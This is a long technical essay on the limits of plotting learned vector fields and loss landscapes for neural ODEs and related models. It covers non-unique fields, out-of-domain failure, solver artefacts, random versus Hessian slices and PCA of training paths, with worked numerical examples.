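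Almost every arrow in the six plots is therefore for a mixture that was not in the training data. For example, the centre of the plot of A against B represents half a unit of each and nothing else. The nearest state in the training data is about 0.5 away, roughly a hundred times the model's typical error. The network had no information about the arrows there, and many different fields can share one trajectory, so it would have been surprising if they had matched.

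The disagreement still matters, because anyone who used the model for a reaction that began with other amounts would be relying on those arrows. But Coelho and colleagues could have found the same fault without a picture by starting the network and the true equations from a few other mixtures and comparing the results. They also needed the field of the true equations to recognise the fault in the picture, and a scientist who trains a neural ODE to discover an unknown law does not have that field.

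A different plane would have tested the network where it had data. Setting C to 1 − B and D to 1 − A at every point of the plot of A against B gives a plane that contains the whole training trajectory. The true arrows on it are (−0.1AB, −0.1AB + 0.05(1 − B)). At B's lowest point on the trajectory, where A is 0.34, the second entry, B's rate of change, is zero, whereas the plot that holds C and D at 0 has B still falling at 0.02 per unit of time. A network's arrow can also point out of the new plane, and the size of its out-of-plane component measures how fast the network breaks the two conservation laws.

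### A significant deviation and a tiny error

The state-space plots follow the training trajectory, so the slice argument does not apply to them. Coelho and colleagues write that in the plot of B against C "the relationship deviates significantly" from the expected one. That is odd because the model's mean squared error is 2.8 × 10⁻⁵, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.005.

Because B + C stays at 1, the true curve in this plot is a straight line that runs from (1, 0) to about (0.59, 0.41) and then back along itself. Even if all of the model's error were in B and C, its point would typically lie only 0.011 from the true one. That is under 3% of the range of C, or a little over a millimetre on a plot five centimetres wide. However, small errors show up well in a curve that should retrace itself, because the outward and return paths separate into a thin loop. An error confined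 to a short stretch of time would also be easier to see.

The other possibility is that the loss and the plot do not measure the same thing, perhaps because the program calculated the loss on short pieces of the curve. An earlier paper gives some idea of how the same kind of network usually performs. In *A Two-Stage Training Method for Modeling Constrained Systems With Neural Networks*, Coelho, Costa and Ferrás (2024) trained a neural ODE with the same layers, learning rate and number of updates on a reaction with the same rate constants. Over four runs, the average mean squared error on the training points was 7.23 × 10⁻³, about 260 times the error in the later case study. That corresponds to a typical error of 0.085, which would be obvious in the plot of B against C. But it should also be obvious in the time plots, which looked similar, so it seems more likely that the error was small and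 the shape of the curve made it conspicuous.

Such deviations "can correspond to fundamentally incorrect qualitative behaviours" such as misplaced attractors, but neither explanation supports that stronger claim here, and a separation of one or two percent does not establish it.

The 2024 paper prints the equation for D as dD/dt = 0.05C. That equation would not keep the total mass constant, as the paper reports, so the data probably came from the version above. The argument about the slices holds for both versions.

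That paper also contains a harsher test than any in the XNODE case studies. Coelho and colleagues trained the network on times 0 to 100 and tested it on times 0 to 200. Over this longer period the average mean squared error rose to 16.8, with a standard deviation of 28.7, in a system where no species exceeds one unit. The large spread suggests that some runs went badly wrong and others did much better. Their measure of how far the predictions violated conservation of mass rose from 0.079 on the training period to 1.28. Calculating this measure requires knowing only that mass is conserved, not the reaction's equations. Training on 150 points instead of 100 reduced the mean squared error to 0.95, which is still poor.

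After time 100, A and C are nearly gone and the real mixture barely changes. A good model would therefore have an attractor at A = 0, B = 1, C = 0 and D = 1, and the field plot of A against D is the only plot that contains this point. By Coelho and colleagues' reading, the network's D increases in that plot when A is between 0.2 and 1 and decreases elsewhere. In the true system nothing consumes D, so it can never decrease. If the network's D was still decreasing at that point, the model would drift away from it once the data ended, which could explain failures like those in the earlier paper. This is a guess, because the two papers describe separately trained networks, and Coelho and colleagues report no test of the later one beyond time 100. The decrease in D is still the most useful observation in the six plots, because it lies close to the training data, it concerns the system's long-term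 behaviour, and a chemist could notice it without knowing the equations.

### More than three variables

XNODE's makers address the objection that few scientific systems have only two variables. For larger systems, they propose projecting the dynamics onto two or three dimensions. The user would choose these dimensions using knowledge of the field, the importance of the variables, or principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most.

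The reaction would have been a good problem to try this on. Its two conservation laws confine all the training states to a plane, so two principal components capture all of the variation. The method would have found the better plane described above from the data alone.

In most larger systems the data will not lie in a plane, so the user of a field plot must again choose values for the variables it omits. Principal components provide directions to plot along, but the dynamics may not depend on them alone. A variable that hardly changed during the measurements could still alter the system's path if it were disturbed.

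Adding a third axis is of limited help. *Neural Langevin Dynamics* found three-dimensional arrow plots hard to read. It also tests its method on a system with known structure, using data from a random walk between three states. At each step, the model saw only 15 numbers, drawn at random around an average specific to the current state. From these it had to learn an energy surface in a hidden space, on which the system tends to move downhill while random noise pushes it around. If the method works, the surface should have one valley for each state.

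In the models that the makers reported, the valleys of the surface usually matched the true states. They took 500 new sequences, let the model place every time step on the surface, and followed the slope down to the nearest valley. The valley matched the true state 92.6% of the time in the simpler version of the model and 82.2% in a version with momentum. They could also draw a slice that showed every valley at once, whatever the number of dimensions, because a plane can pass through all three minima. The fixed values in XNODE's slices came from the start of the experiment and had no connection to the features of the learned field.

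The depths of the valleys were less reliable than their number. In a second experiment, the system spent 45%, 35% and 20% of its time in the three states, while the shares calculated from the learned surface were about 53%, 38% and 9%. The order was right, but the rarest state had less than half its true share, so someone looking at a contour plot of that surface would have counted the states correctly and badly underestimated one of them. The makers suspect that they trained these models for too short a time.

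For the first experiment, the makers reported the five models whose calculated shares most closely matched the true ones, which they could identify only because they knew the true shares. They also had trouble with training, and the loss sometimes jumped by several orders of magnitude or became NaN (not a number). The 92.6% therefore describes the method at its best, and a scientist with real data would not know which of several trained models to trust.

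Even so, this is better evidence than a comparison of plots by eye. Another researcher can calculate the number of valleys, the share of time in each and the accuracy of the labels, and compare them with the truth. Coelho and colleagues could have done something similar by reporting the average difference between the true and learned arrows, separately for states near the training curve and states far from it.

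### Makers as readers

The people who read the plots in these case studies had designed the tool, chosen the systems and plotted the correct answers, yet they still misread some of the plots. Coelho and colleagues write of the network's plot of A against B in the chemical reaction that "an increase in A(t) initially leads to a decrease in B(t)". In the true reaction, A only falls, from 1 towards 0, while B first falls and then recovers. They read the curve from left to right, which is backwards in time, and inferred a cause from its shape. An arrowhead on the curve, or colour that changed with time, would have prevented the mistake.

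Readers who did not know the system would presumably make such mistakes more often, but how much more often is unknown, since no one else read the plots. The case studies also include no faulty model with plausible plots. Such models must exist, because a network can match all of XNODE's plots on the six slices and still be wrong at the mixtures between them, just as the reaction network fitted its training curve and was wrong on the slices.

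The chemical reaction example shows that plots can reveal a fault in a network with a low training loss, but not how often this happens. Even if the three systems had been a random sample of scientific problems and the plots had misled nobody in any of them, the result would still be compatible, at the 95% level, with a tool that misleads its users up to 63% of the time. The real uncertainty is larger because the makers chose the systems and report one final error for each. Estimating how often the plots help and how often they mislead would require training many networks, some sound and some faulty, and showing the plots to readers who do not know which is which.

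## Tests on systems whose true equations are known

When the true equations are known, a researcher can compare a neural ODE's trajectories with the true ones, or its vector field with the true field. Training normally uses only the trajectories. In Coelho and colleagues' test on a chemical reaction, the model's trajectories matched the true ones, but most of the arrows they plotted for its vector field did not match the true field.

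### Three fields that share a trajectory

Suppose every measurement comes from a point that moves anticlockwise round the unit circle at speed 1. All three fields in the table, where r is the distance from the origin, produce exactly this motion.

| Field | Formula | Radial speed at r = 0.5 | Radius after 1 unit of time, starting from r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | (−y, x) | 0 | 0.500 |
| Attracting | (−y, x) + (1 − r²)(x, y) | +0.375 | 0.843 |
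| Repelling | (−y, x) − (1 − r²)(x, y) | −0.375 | 0.208 |

On the circle, r is 1 and the extra term vanishes, so the three fields are equal at every data point. A solver that starts at (1, 0) traces the same path under each field. A neural ODE that had learned any one of them would have a loss of exactly zero.

A point at distance r from the origin moves outward at speed (x · dx/dt + y · dy/dt)/r. The rotation contributes −xy + yx = 0, and the extra term contributes r(1 − r²) in the attracting field and −r(1 − r²) in the repelling one, or ±0.375 at r = 0.5. Under the attracting field, every starting state except the origin ends up on the circle. Under the repelling field, a point that starts 1% outside the circle escapes to infinity in just under 2 units of time. If the circle were a biological rhythm, the rhythm would recover from a disturbance under the attracting field, but the slightest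 disturbance would destroy it under the repelling field.

Field plots of the three networks look completely different. Each plot shows its network correctly, but all three networks are equally consistent with the training data. If a user saw arrows converging on the circle and reported that the system has a stable rhythm, they would be describing how the network happened to extrapolate beyond its training data.

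Adding a term that is zero everywhere along a trajectory changes the true field but leaves that trajectory unchanged. In the predator–prey system, a quantity H stays constant along each loop and equals −0.7464 on the loop through (40, 9), so adding (H + 0.7464) times any field preserves that loop. Some of these additions turn the neighbouring loops into spirals. The neural ODE in *MPINeuralODE* fitted its training curves but spiralled elsewhere, so it may have learned a field of this kind.

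More trajectories narrow the choice of field. A second curve starting at r = 0.5 would rule out two of the three fields, but not a field with an added term that vanishes on both circles. Closely spaced curves narrow the choice further, because a smooth network cannot change much between them.

### States that the training data never reached

*Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (Göring, Hess and colleagues, 2024) examines when a model trained on part of a system's state space can correctly predict the system's behaviour in the rest. This depends on how much the modeller already knows about the form of the equations.

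The first method tested was SINDy, which fits the rates of change with a short sum of terms from a library the user supplies, such as x, xy and x³. If the library contains the right terms, one trajectory is enough to recover the field everywhere, unless the trajectory satisfies an algebraic equation in those terms. The demonstration, which is similar to the three-field example, used a polynomial field that has the unit circle as a solution and reduces to (2y, −2x), a clockwise rotation, on the circle. SINDy did not find the correct field from data on the circle, but it did from a trajectory that started at (0.6, 0.4) and contained a different cycle.

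The library contained every product of powers of x and y up to total degree six, which gives 28 coefficients for each component of the field. Polynomials with the factor x² + y² − 1 are zero on the circle, and they account for 15 of the 28 dimensions. Data on the circle therefore determine only 13 independent combinations of coefficients for each component and leave the other 15 undetermined.

The chemical reaction has the same problem, because A + D and B + C stay at 1. The predator–prey loop does not, because the quantity that stays constant along it contains logarithms, which a polynomial cannot reproduce. With the right terms, SINDy could in principle recover the predator–prey equations from the single curve that Coelho and colleagues used.

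A neural network has no such library. Göring and colleagues proved that for systems with several attractors, infinitely many smooth fields have zero error in the region that supplied the data and a substantial error elsewhere. They then trained three kinds of model on the Duffing system,

dx/dt = y

dy/dt = −0.5y + x − 0.1x³,

which behaves like a ball with friction in a valley with two hollows. The ball comes to rest at x = 3.16 or x = −3.16, depending on where it starts. The set of starting states that lead to one resting place is its basin of attraction.

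One study used four trajectories from one basin of a system with two basins of attraction to train a neural ODE, a recurrent network and a reservoir computer (a large random network in which only the output weights are trained), 50 times each. It then started every model from a grid of points covering both basins. The models followed the training trajectories well but failed in the other basin, and more data from the first basin did not help. The same architectures could learn both basins when the data came from both, so they were able to represent the correct vector field.

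In another experiment, they took 20 recurrent networks that already reproduced both basins and retrained each one 20 times on data from only one basin. The error in that basin hardly changed, but the error in the other rose about twentyfold. A network that starts with the correct field can therefore lose it where the data no longer constrain it. The field that replaces it is also biased, since every untrained recurrent network they examined had just one resting state when given the small random starting weights that researchers typically use.

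A field plot can mislead by looking too simple. A model trained on data from only one of the Duffing system's two wells will often produce a field whose arrows lead smoothly from all over the plane to the resting state in that well. The plot looks tidier than the true one, and a reader who did not know about the second well would have no reason to doubt it.

Göring and colleagues surveyed 59 papers on learning dynamical systems from data. Only three used systems with several attractors, so most tests in the field could not have shown whether a method handles such systems. Only six used experimental data. The most common choices were three-dimensional chaotic systems, in 29 papers, and linear models or simple oscillators, in 24.

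### Conditions that the training data never covered

The unseen region can also be a range of values for some constant in the equations. In the Lorenz system, a simplified model of convection in the atmosphere, a constant ρ sets how strongly the fluid is heated:

dx/dt = σ(y − x)

dy/dt = x(ρ − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − βz.

In the Lorenz system, the state settles at one of two resting points for moderate ρ, and the system becomes chaotic near ρ = 24.74. Trede, Doll and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, trained neural ODEs only on the settled regime, with a learned parameter in place of ρ, and then extrapolated that parameter into the chaotic regime.

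One test compared ten standard models with ten whose training penalised unnecessary dependence on ρ. The two kinds were about equally accurate in the settled regime. The standard models failed at the transition to chaos, while the penalised ones reproduced the true behaviour far beyond their training range.

The difference lay in the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that describe how each rate responds to a small change in each state variable. In the true equations, ρ appears in only one entry of this matrix. In the standard model, many entries changed with ρ, by amounts that did little harm in the training range but grew as ρ moved away from it. Trede and colleagues plotted the change in every entry, which distinguished two models that could not be told apart by their trajectories in the training range. The plot was useful, but to interpret it a reader has to know that only a few entries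 should change with ρ, and Trede and colleagues acknowledge that this sparsity may not hold in every system.

### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

A model can even predict new cases almost perfectly without having learned the law behind them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. Each was a sequence of 1,000 observations of the positions of a sun and its planets. On solar systems the network had not seen, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, meaning they accounted for almost all the variation in position, so plots of predicted and true orbits would have been impossible to tell apart.

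This network outputs a planet's next position, so it has no vector field to draw. Vafa and colleagues instead trained it further to output the gravitational force on each planet. They supplied 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and the network predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to express its predictions in terms of the two masses and the distance between them. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, one of which, F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), does not depend on distance. The same procedure returned Newton's law for a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, so the search method can recover the law.

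Even a network that had learned the orbits perfectly would often have been unable to work out the size of the force, so the failure there is weaker evidence against the network than it appears. The force is proportional to the planet's mass, but a planet's orbit depends on the mass of its sun and hardly at all on its own, and the simulation left out the planets' pull on one another. The only clue to a planet's mass would be the slight wobble of its sun. Jupiter shifts our Sun by about 0.005 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun), and the network received positions in bins about 0.014 units wide. The comparison model was given the masses.

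This objection does not explain the poor force predictions for our own solar system, where the direction of the force and the way it weakens along an orbit do not depend on the planet's mass. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network relied on separate rules of thumb for different parts of the data. They found something similar in networks trained on the board game Othello. When they trained one further to output the board, its boards often had pieces wrong but still gave the correct set of legal moves, which was all that its original training had required.

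Building known physics into a network can push it towards the true law. Vafa and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which Lemos and others built Newton's laws of motion into a graph neural network and then recovered his law of gravitation from it. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) starts from the transformer's failure, says the cause is unclear, and studies how such built-in assumptions shape what a transformer learns.

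### The solver's part in the fit

Training adjusts a neural ODE's network until the network and solver together fit the data. If the solver takes coarse steps, the network learns to compensate for the solver's errors, so the vector field shown on the dashboard differs from the one the trajectories seem to follow.

For example, the one-weight model dx/dt = θx can be fitted to a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles in one unit of time, so that the true θ is 0.693. With two Euler steps of 0.5, the model predicts (1 + 0.5θ)² at time 1, which equals 2 when θ = 0.828. This θ also gives the exact value at time 0.5, so the model fits both points perfectly. But the arrows in its vector field are about 20% too long everywhere, and an accurate solver would give 2.29 at time 1 instead of 2.

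In the circle example the compensation changes the kind of behaviour. Suppose measurements come every 0.5 units of time and the solver takes one Euler step between them. An Euler step follows a straight line, so a step along the true arrow (−y, x) ends outside the circle. To land on the next measurement, the arrow has to point slightly inward. The linear field that does this exactly is

0.959 (−y, x) − 0.245 (x, y),

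where 0.959 is sin(0.5)/0.5 and −0.245 is (cos(0.5) − 1)/0.5. A plot of this field shows arrows spiralling into the origin, and a reader would conclude that the rhythm dies out. Run with its own solver, the model goes round the circle forever. An accurate solver would shrink the radius from 1 to about 0.21 in the time of one true revolution.

Halving the step size exposes the problem even when the true equations are unknown. With steps of 0.25, the same field shrinks the radius to 0.45 in one revolution, whereas a field that did not depend on the solver would give nearly the same trajectory at both step sizes. Training with smaller steps reduces the error in proportion. At a training step of 0.1, the false inward speed is 0.050 instead of 0.245.

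The inward term comes from the second-order part of the motion, which a straight step leaves out. Trede and colleagues derive the same kind of term for models that jump from one time to the next, and use its size to estimate how far such a model can safely extrapolate. Models that learn a rate of change avoid this limit, but only if the solver is accurate enough for the learned rate to match the system's actual rate of change.

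Other training aids can also bring a model's curve closer to the data than its learned equation would alone. Chaotic systems are hard to fit because small errors grow exponentially, so Chesebro, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Machine Learning of Chaotic Systems Learns Reduced-Order Equations for Neural Populations*, add a feedback term K × (data − prediction) that pulls the model towards the measurements during training. In the one-weight model, feedback with K = 10 keeps the curve within 2% of the data even when θ = 0.5, a growth rate 28% too low. Without the feedback, the same model ends 18% below the data.

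Chesebro and colleagues deal with this by turning the learned term into an explicit formula, then running the equations with the feedback reduced or removed. They recovered the correct form of the equations for the Rössler system, a standard chaotic example, and for a real electrical circuit, even when one measured variable had noise five times as large as its signal. They note that with perfect data, the feedback does not change which models have zero loss, but more than one structure may have zero loss. The three circle fields, for example, would all still have it.

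### When the parts of a field are not unique

The fields so far had few variables. Laber, Eliassi-Rad and Klein (2026), in *When do neural ordinary differential equations generalize on complex networks?*, studied systems with 64 to 8,192 variables, one for each node of a graph, such as people who can infect one another or genes that regulate one another. Their equations all have the form

dx_i/dt = f(x_i) + Σ_j A_ij h_ego(x_i) h_alt(x_j),

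where A_ij is 1 if nodes i and j are connected and 0 otherwise. The function f describes a node left alone, and the product of h_ego and h_alt describes the effect of each neighbour. They gave each function its own small neural network.

This design avoids the problem with slices of a high-dimensional space. Three functions of one variable determine the whole field in any number of dimensions, and a display can draw each function as a curve without holding other variables fixed.

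The curves are not unique, because the data constrain only the product of h_ego and h_alt. In Laber and colleagues' epidemic model, the true functions are h_ego(x) = 1 − x and h_alt(x) = 1.2x. A network that learned 2(1 − x) and 0.6x would make the same predictions, but a plot would show h_ego at twice its true height and h_alt at half. Before plotting, they divided one curve by a constant and multiplied the other by it, choosing the constant that brought both as close as possible to the true functions. After this adjustment most of the curves matched well, with some deviations near the ends of the plotted range.

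They used the adjusted curves only for illustration, not in their quantitative analysis. This was right because the adjustment requires knowing the true law. They also warn that opposite errors in the two curves can cancel in the product, so a visible mismatch may not make the product wrong. A researcher who doesn't know the law could instead draw the product h_ego(x_i) h_alt(x_j) as a heatmap over the two states, which removes the arbitrary constant.

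A graph can introduce another ambiguity. If every node has exactly k neighbours, adding a constant c to h_alt and subtracting c · k · h_ego from f changes no predictions. The heatmap would not remove this ambiguity, but varying the number of neighbours between nodes does, because no single correction to f then works for all of them.

Hidden variables cause the same difficulty on a larger scale. Some models describe measurements as the output of a hidden state with its own vector field, and many hidden fields can give the same output. If the output ignores one hidden variable, that variable can behave in any way, and a plot of it may show loops or attractors with no counterpart in the data. One safeguard is an injective readout, which never maps two different hidden states to the same output. *Expressive dynamics models with nonlinear injective readouts* (2023) applies such readouts to neural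 activity to recover its hidden features reliably. An injective readout still does not fix the coordinates. Stretching one hidden axis by a factor of three, and adjusting the readout to match, turns a circle into an ellipse and changes most of the arrows without changing any prediction.

### Measurements in place of reading a plot

Held-out starting states are the most direct test of a field, but they have to lie where the candidate models could disagree. In the circle example, a single run from r = 0.5 distinguishes all three models after one unit of time, while a run from an unused point on the circle would distinguish none of them, because all three are exact there. Vafa and colleagues' held-out solar systems resembled the training ones in a similar way, which is why a model could reach an R² of 0.9999 on them and still get the forces wrong.

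For chaotic systems, point-by-point error is useless after a short time, since even a perfect model drifts from the true path if its starting state is slightly off. Göring and colleagues replace it with two measures, averaged over a grid of starting states. One compares how much time the true and learned trajectories spend in each part of the state space. The other counts the share of starting states whose long-term behaviour is wrong. To pass, a model must have an attractor close to the true one and Lyapunov exponents (the rates at which neighbouring trajectories separate or converge) with the right signs, the largest within 25% of its true value.

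A model that misses an attractor provably has an error proportional to the size of that attractor's basin. A Duffing model that captures only one of the two wells would fail on about half of a grid spread evenly over both. A field plot of the model does not measure this error.

The eigenvalues of the Jacobian at a fixed point (equilibrium) summarise a field's behaviour nearby in a few numbers. If all of them have negative real parts, small disturbances die away. If any has a positive real part, some disturbances grow, and a nonzero imaginary part means that the system oscillates. All three circle fields have a fixed point at the origin, where the eigenvalues are ±i for the neutral field, 1 ± i for the field with an attracting circle and −1 ± i for the field with a repelling circle.

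A smooth change of coordinates also leaves the eigenvalues unchanged, though it alters the arrows, so eigenvalues are a fair basis for comparing hidden-state models. An experimenter could test them without the true equations by giving the system a small push and measuring the response. At the Duffing system's resting points, for example, the eigenvalues are −0.25 ± 1.39i, so a small push should set off an oscillation with a period of about 4.5 time units that fades by a factor of e every 4 units.

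Laber and colleagues show that a fixed point's location needs checking too. They ran each learned model to time 10, refined the end state with Newton's method until the rates were zero, and computed the eigenvalues there. The largest eigenvalue was negative for all five systems and all graph sizes, so disturbances die away in every model, as they do in the true systems. But on large graphs where a few nodes have very many connections, the models often settled at the wrong values.

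The cause is again a region without data. In their model of population dynamics, each node obeys dx_i/dt = −0.5x_i² + Σ_j A_ij √x_j, and the training runs started from values between 0 and 10. If every node has 10 neighbours, the population settles at about 7.4. A node with 1,000 such neighbours settles at about 74, far outside the range of both the training data and the plotted curves. A model can therefore have good-looking curves and a wrong fixed point. This search also misses some fixed points, because a run forward in time ends only at attracting states. Starting Newton's method from many scattered points would find the repelling states and saddles too.

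A direct comparison of the fields takes the squared difference between the learned and true arrows and averages it over the state space, with a weight for each state. For a density ρ(x) of training data, the error is

E = ∫ ‖f_θ(x) − f(x)‖² ρ(x) dx.

The error E depends on how the points are weighted. If all the data lie exactly on the circle, weighting by the data makes E zero for each of the three fields, whichever of them is true. If every point of the unit disc has equal weight, the mean squared difference between the neutral and attracting fields is 1/12, a sixth of the neutral field's mean squared speed. The data-weighted error measures how well the network learned what could be learned from the data, and the equally weighted error measures how far a user could trust the rest of the plot. A display could show both by fading the arrows where the data are sparse.

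Scatter in the data complicates the weight, because a density computed from the recorded points is the same whether the scatter comes from the system's motion or from measurement error. Suppose the points lie around the circle with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the system really visited those states, enough data would distinguish the neutral field from the attracting one, since they differ there by about 10% of the speed. If the scatter is only measurement error, the system never left the circle and the data contain no information about the arrows beside it.

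Expansions of the flow describe how a whole neighbourhood of starting states moves. The flow is the function that takes a starting state and a time and returns the state at that time. Izzo, Origer and colleagues (2025), in *High-order expansion of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations flows*, write it as a polynomial in the deviation from a chosen starting state, up to fourth order, and can stop the clock at an event, such as a spacecraft reaching a surface. For the attracting circle field, a start at radius 1 + δ leads after one unit of time to a radius of about

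1 + 0.135δ − 0.176δ².

The coefficient 0.135 measures how strongly the circle attracts. It would be 1 for the neutral field and 7.39 for the repelling field, so it distinguishes the three fields even though all the data lie on the circle. For a start at r = 0.5, the first-order formula gives 0.932 and the second-order formula gives 0.888, compared with the exact value of 0.843. The polynomial is most accurate near the chosen trajectory, and adding higher-order terms extends the range over which it is useful.

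The computation required rises steeply with the number of quantities that may vary. A fourth-order expansion in four state variables has 69 coefficients for each output. Also varying the 18 parameters of the smallest model that Izzo and colleagues studied raises this to 14,949. For their drone-racing model, with 16 state variables and 2,788 parameters, the number would be about 2.6 trillion. Izzo and colleagues therefore recommend varying only a few states and physical constants while keeping the trained weights fixed.

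The expansion describes the learned model exactly but doesn't show whether that model is right. Izzo and colleagues trained a network with 18 parameters on Canadian hare and lynx records from 1900 to 1920, then used it to work out when hunting should begin to steer both populations to a target. From a starting point of 24,700 hares and 8,600 lynx, adding 50 hares (0.2%) and 80 lynx (0.9%) moved the best start of the season by 72 days. Errors of a similar size in the learned vector field could plausibly move the date just as far, and they would be too small to see on an arrow plot.

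## What mathematics says about flat pictures of training

A flat screen can show a two-variable vector field in full, but not a training path. The Burgers network has 3,021 parameters, so a flat picture of its training leaves out all but two dimensions. Whoever draws the picture chooses those two, and some common choices produce much the same shapes for very different networks.

### How to draw a slice

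A slice plots the loss L(θ* + αu + βv), where the directions u and v each have one number per parameter. A program computes the loss of the altered network for every pair (α, β) on a grid and colours the grid point accordingly. A 20 by 20 grid requires 400 altered networks, hardly any of which will have occurred during training.

The usual way to pick a direction is to draw each of its components at random from a normal distribution. Two such directions are nearly perpendicular when there are many parameters. With 3,021 parameters, the angle between them is usually within two degrees of a right angle.

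The length of the directions also matters. *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2017) points out that in a network of rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, one can multiply one layer's weights by 10 and divide the next layer's by 10 without changing any output. For example, suppose a network with two weights returns w₂ · max(0, w₁x) and should return 1 at x = 1. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both do this. But the loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)² has a largest curvature of w₁² + w₂² at these points, which is 2 for the first pair and 100.01 for the second. Plotted with the same step size, the loss would look like a broad valley around the first pair and a narrow ravine around the second, even though both pairs compute the same function.

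Li and colleagues saw this effect in an image classifier that they trained with small and with large batches of data. When they added a penalty on large weights, the solution that had looked sharper now looked flatter than the other, although the small-batch network did better on new images both times. They corrected for this with filter normalization, which rescales each random direction so that the part for each unit is as long as that unit's weights. Sharper plots then went with higher error on new data. Most PINNs use smooth units such as tanh, because a rectified unit has no useful second derivative to put into an equation. The exact rescaling trick fails for tanh, but the size of the weights still affects how wide a valley looks.

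### Why a random slice turns a saddle into a bowl

The Hessian determines the shape of the loss surface near a point where the gradient is zero. Its eigenvectors are N perpendicular directions, where N is the number of parameters, and its eigenvalues κ₁, …, κ_N are the curvatures along them. The point is a minimum if all the curvatures are positive and a saddle if some are negative, in which case training could still reduce the loss.

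Now take a step of length r along a random unit direction whose components along the eigenvectors are u₁, …, u_N. The loss changes by

½ r² (κ₁u₁² + κ₂u₂² + … + κ_N u_N²),

so the curvature in the plot is the sum in brackets. The squares add up to 1, which makes this sum a weighted average of all N curvatures. A random direction favours no eigenvector, so each weight is 1/N on average, and the expected curvature is trace(H)/N, the plain mean of the eigenvalues. The standard deviation around that mean is √(2V/(N + 2)), where V is the variance of the eigenvalues.

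Suppose a network has 1,000 parameters, and 900 of its curvatures are +1 and 100 are −1. These curvatures have mean 0.8 and variance V = 0.36, so the curvature along a random direction has mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.027. It would have to fall 30 standard deviations below its mean to be negative. A random slice will therefore almost certainly show a nearly round bowl, even though the loss falls in a hundred independent directions.

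The plotted curvature is an average, and an average of positive numbers can't be negative, so a slice that curves downward proves that the full surface also curves downward in some direction. Upward curvature throughout a slice, however, gives almost no information about the directions the slice leaves out.

*Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions* (Böttcher and Wheeler, 2022) proves the result about the mean and includes simulations of it on saddles whose curvatures are all +1 or −1. For such saddles, if the mean curvature m is close to zero, the share of random slices that show a saddle is about 0.71 · exp(−Nm²/4). The first three rows of the table use this formula.

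| Upward directions | Downward directions | Mean curvature | Random slices that show a saddle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 0 | 71% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 0.05 | 19% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 0.11 | 0.3% |
| 900 | 100 | 0.8 | Practically none |

Böttcher and Wheeler simulated 10,000 slices of a saddle with 1,000 upward directions, and only about 0.5% of the slices showed a saddle. One of their formulas gives that saddle 900 downward directions and another gives it 800, which fits the 0.5% far better. They estimate that about 25% of slices through a balanced saddle do not show it. This is slightly below the 29% implied by the table because they treated the slice's two curvatures as independent.

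Averaging the Hessians of many random slices can still hide a saddle. If the saddle is balanced, its upward and downward curvatures cancel and the surface looks flat. Böttcher and Wheeler therefore advise against judging a network by how flat its random slices look, but they find the slices useful for estimating the trace of the Hessian with little computation.

Random slices also hide differences in curvature between directions. Suppose a surface has curvature 1 along 10 of its principal directions and 0 along the other 990. In a typical random slice, the steepest direction curves only about 2.2 times as much as the shallowest. The plot shows a slightly oval bowl, although the surface an optimiser would have to cope with is steep in a few directions and level in the rest.

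### Slices along the steepest directions

Böttcher and Wheeler propose using the Hessian's eigenvectors with the largest positive and the largest negative curvature as the two directions. Writing out the Hessian of a large network is impractical, since a network with 855,770 parameters has about 730 billion second derivatives. But a program can multiply the Hessian by any vector by differentiating the gradient's dot product with that vector, and an iterative method can find the two eigenvectors from such products alone.

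The test covered two image classifiers. ResNet-56 has 855,770 parameters, and its largest and most negative curvatures were 5,007.9 and −16.4. DenseNet-121 has almost 7 million parameters, and its corresponding curvatures were 1,937.5 and −109.1. For both networks, random slices showed a minimum, while the Hessian slices showed a saddle. In DenseNet-121, moving about 0.2 along the downward direction that the random slices missed cut the training loss more than tenfold. The loss on new images was large at that point, so the move would have made the classifier worse.

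A Hessian slice has the opposite bias from a random one because it shows only the extremes. Two sharply curved directions out of 855,770 can make a mostly flat surface look like a ravine. The study of evolutionary optimisation described earlier used the two most sharply curved directions, which may account for part of the ruggedness it found in PINNs. The Hessian also describes curvature only at the centre of the plot. Ripples further out come from higher derivatives, which neither the trace nor the eigenvalues measure.

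### Smooth curves from random walks

Unlike slices, which show the surface, principal component plots show the training path. To make one, a program stores the parameters after each update and subtracts their average. Principal component analysis then finds the two directions along which the stored points vary most, and the program plots the points' coordinates along them as a curve. Researchers usually report the share of the total variance along these two directions. Li and colleagues concluded from such plots that training paths lie in "an extremely low dimensional space".

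*PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) derives what the same procedure gives for a random walk, a path with no structure. Each position in the walk is the previous one plus a random step with mean zero. If the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps, any two steps are nearly perpendicular. With steps of length 1, the inner product of the positions after s and t steps is then approximately the smaller of s and t. The principal components depend only on these inner products, so they reflect the order of the steps but not their directions.

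The resulting components are cosine waves. At step t of n, the kth coordinate is proportional to (1/k) cos(πkt/n), and the kth component holds a share of the variance equal to 6/(π²k²), so the first holds 61% and the second 15%. If the first coordinate is x = cos φ, the second is ½ cos 2φ, which equals x² − ½, so the plot shows a smooth parabola. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 random steps in 10,000 dimensions and found an almost exact match. Pure noise therefore produces a smooth arc that accounts for about three quarters of the variance.

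They also studied a random walk inside a bowl, where the position moves a fraction α of the way back to the bottom before each random step. In many dimensions, the walk drifts outward until it is 1/√(α(2 − α)) step lengths from the bottom, which is 7.1 for α = 0.01, and then wanders at that distance indefinitely. If the bowl is steeper in some directions than in others, the shallowest directions dominate the principal components. A principal component plot therefore emphasises directions in which the loss hardly changes, unlike a Hessian slice, which emphasises those in which it changes most.

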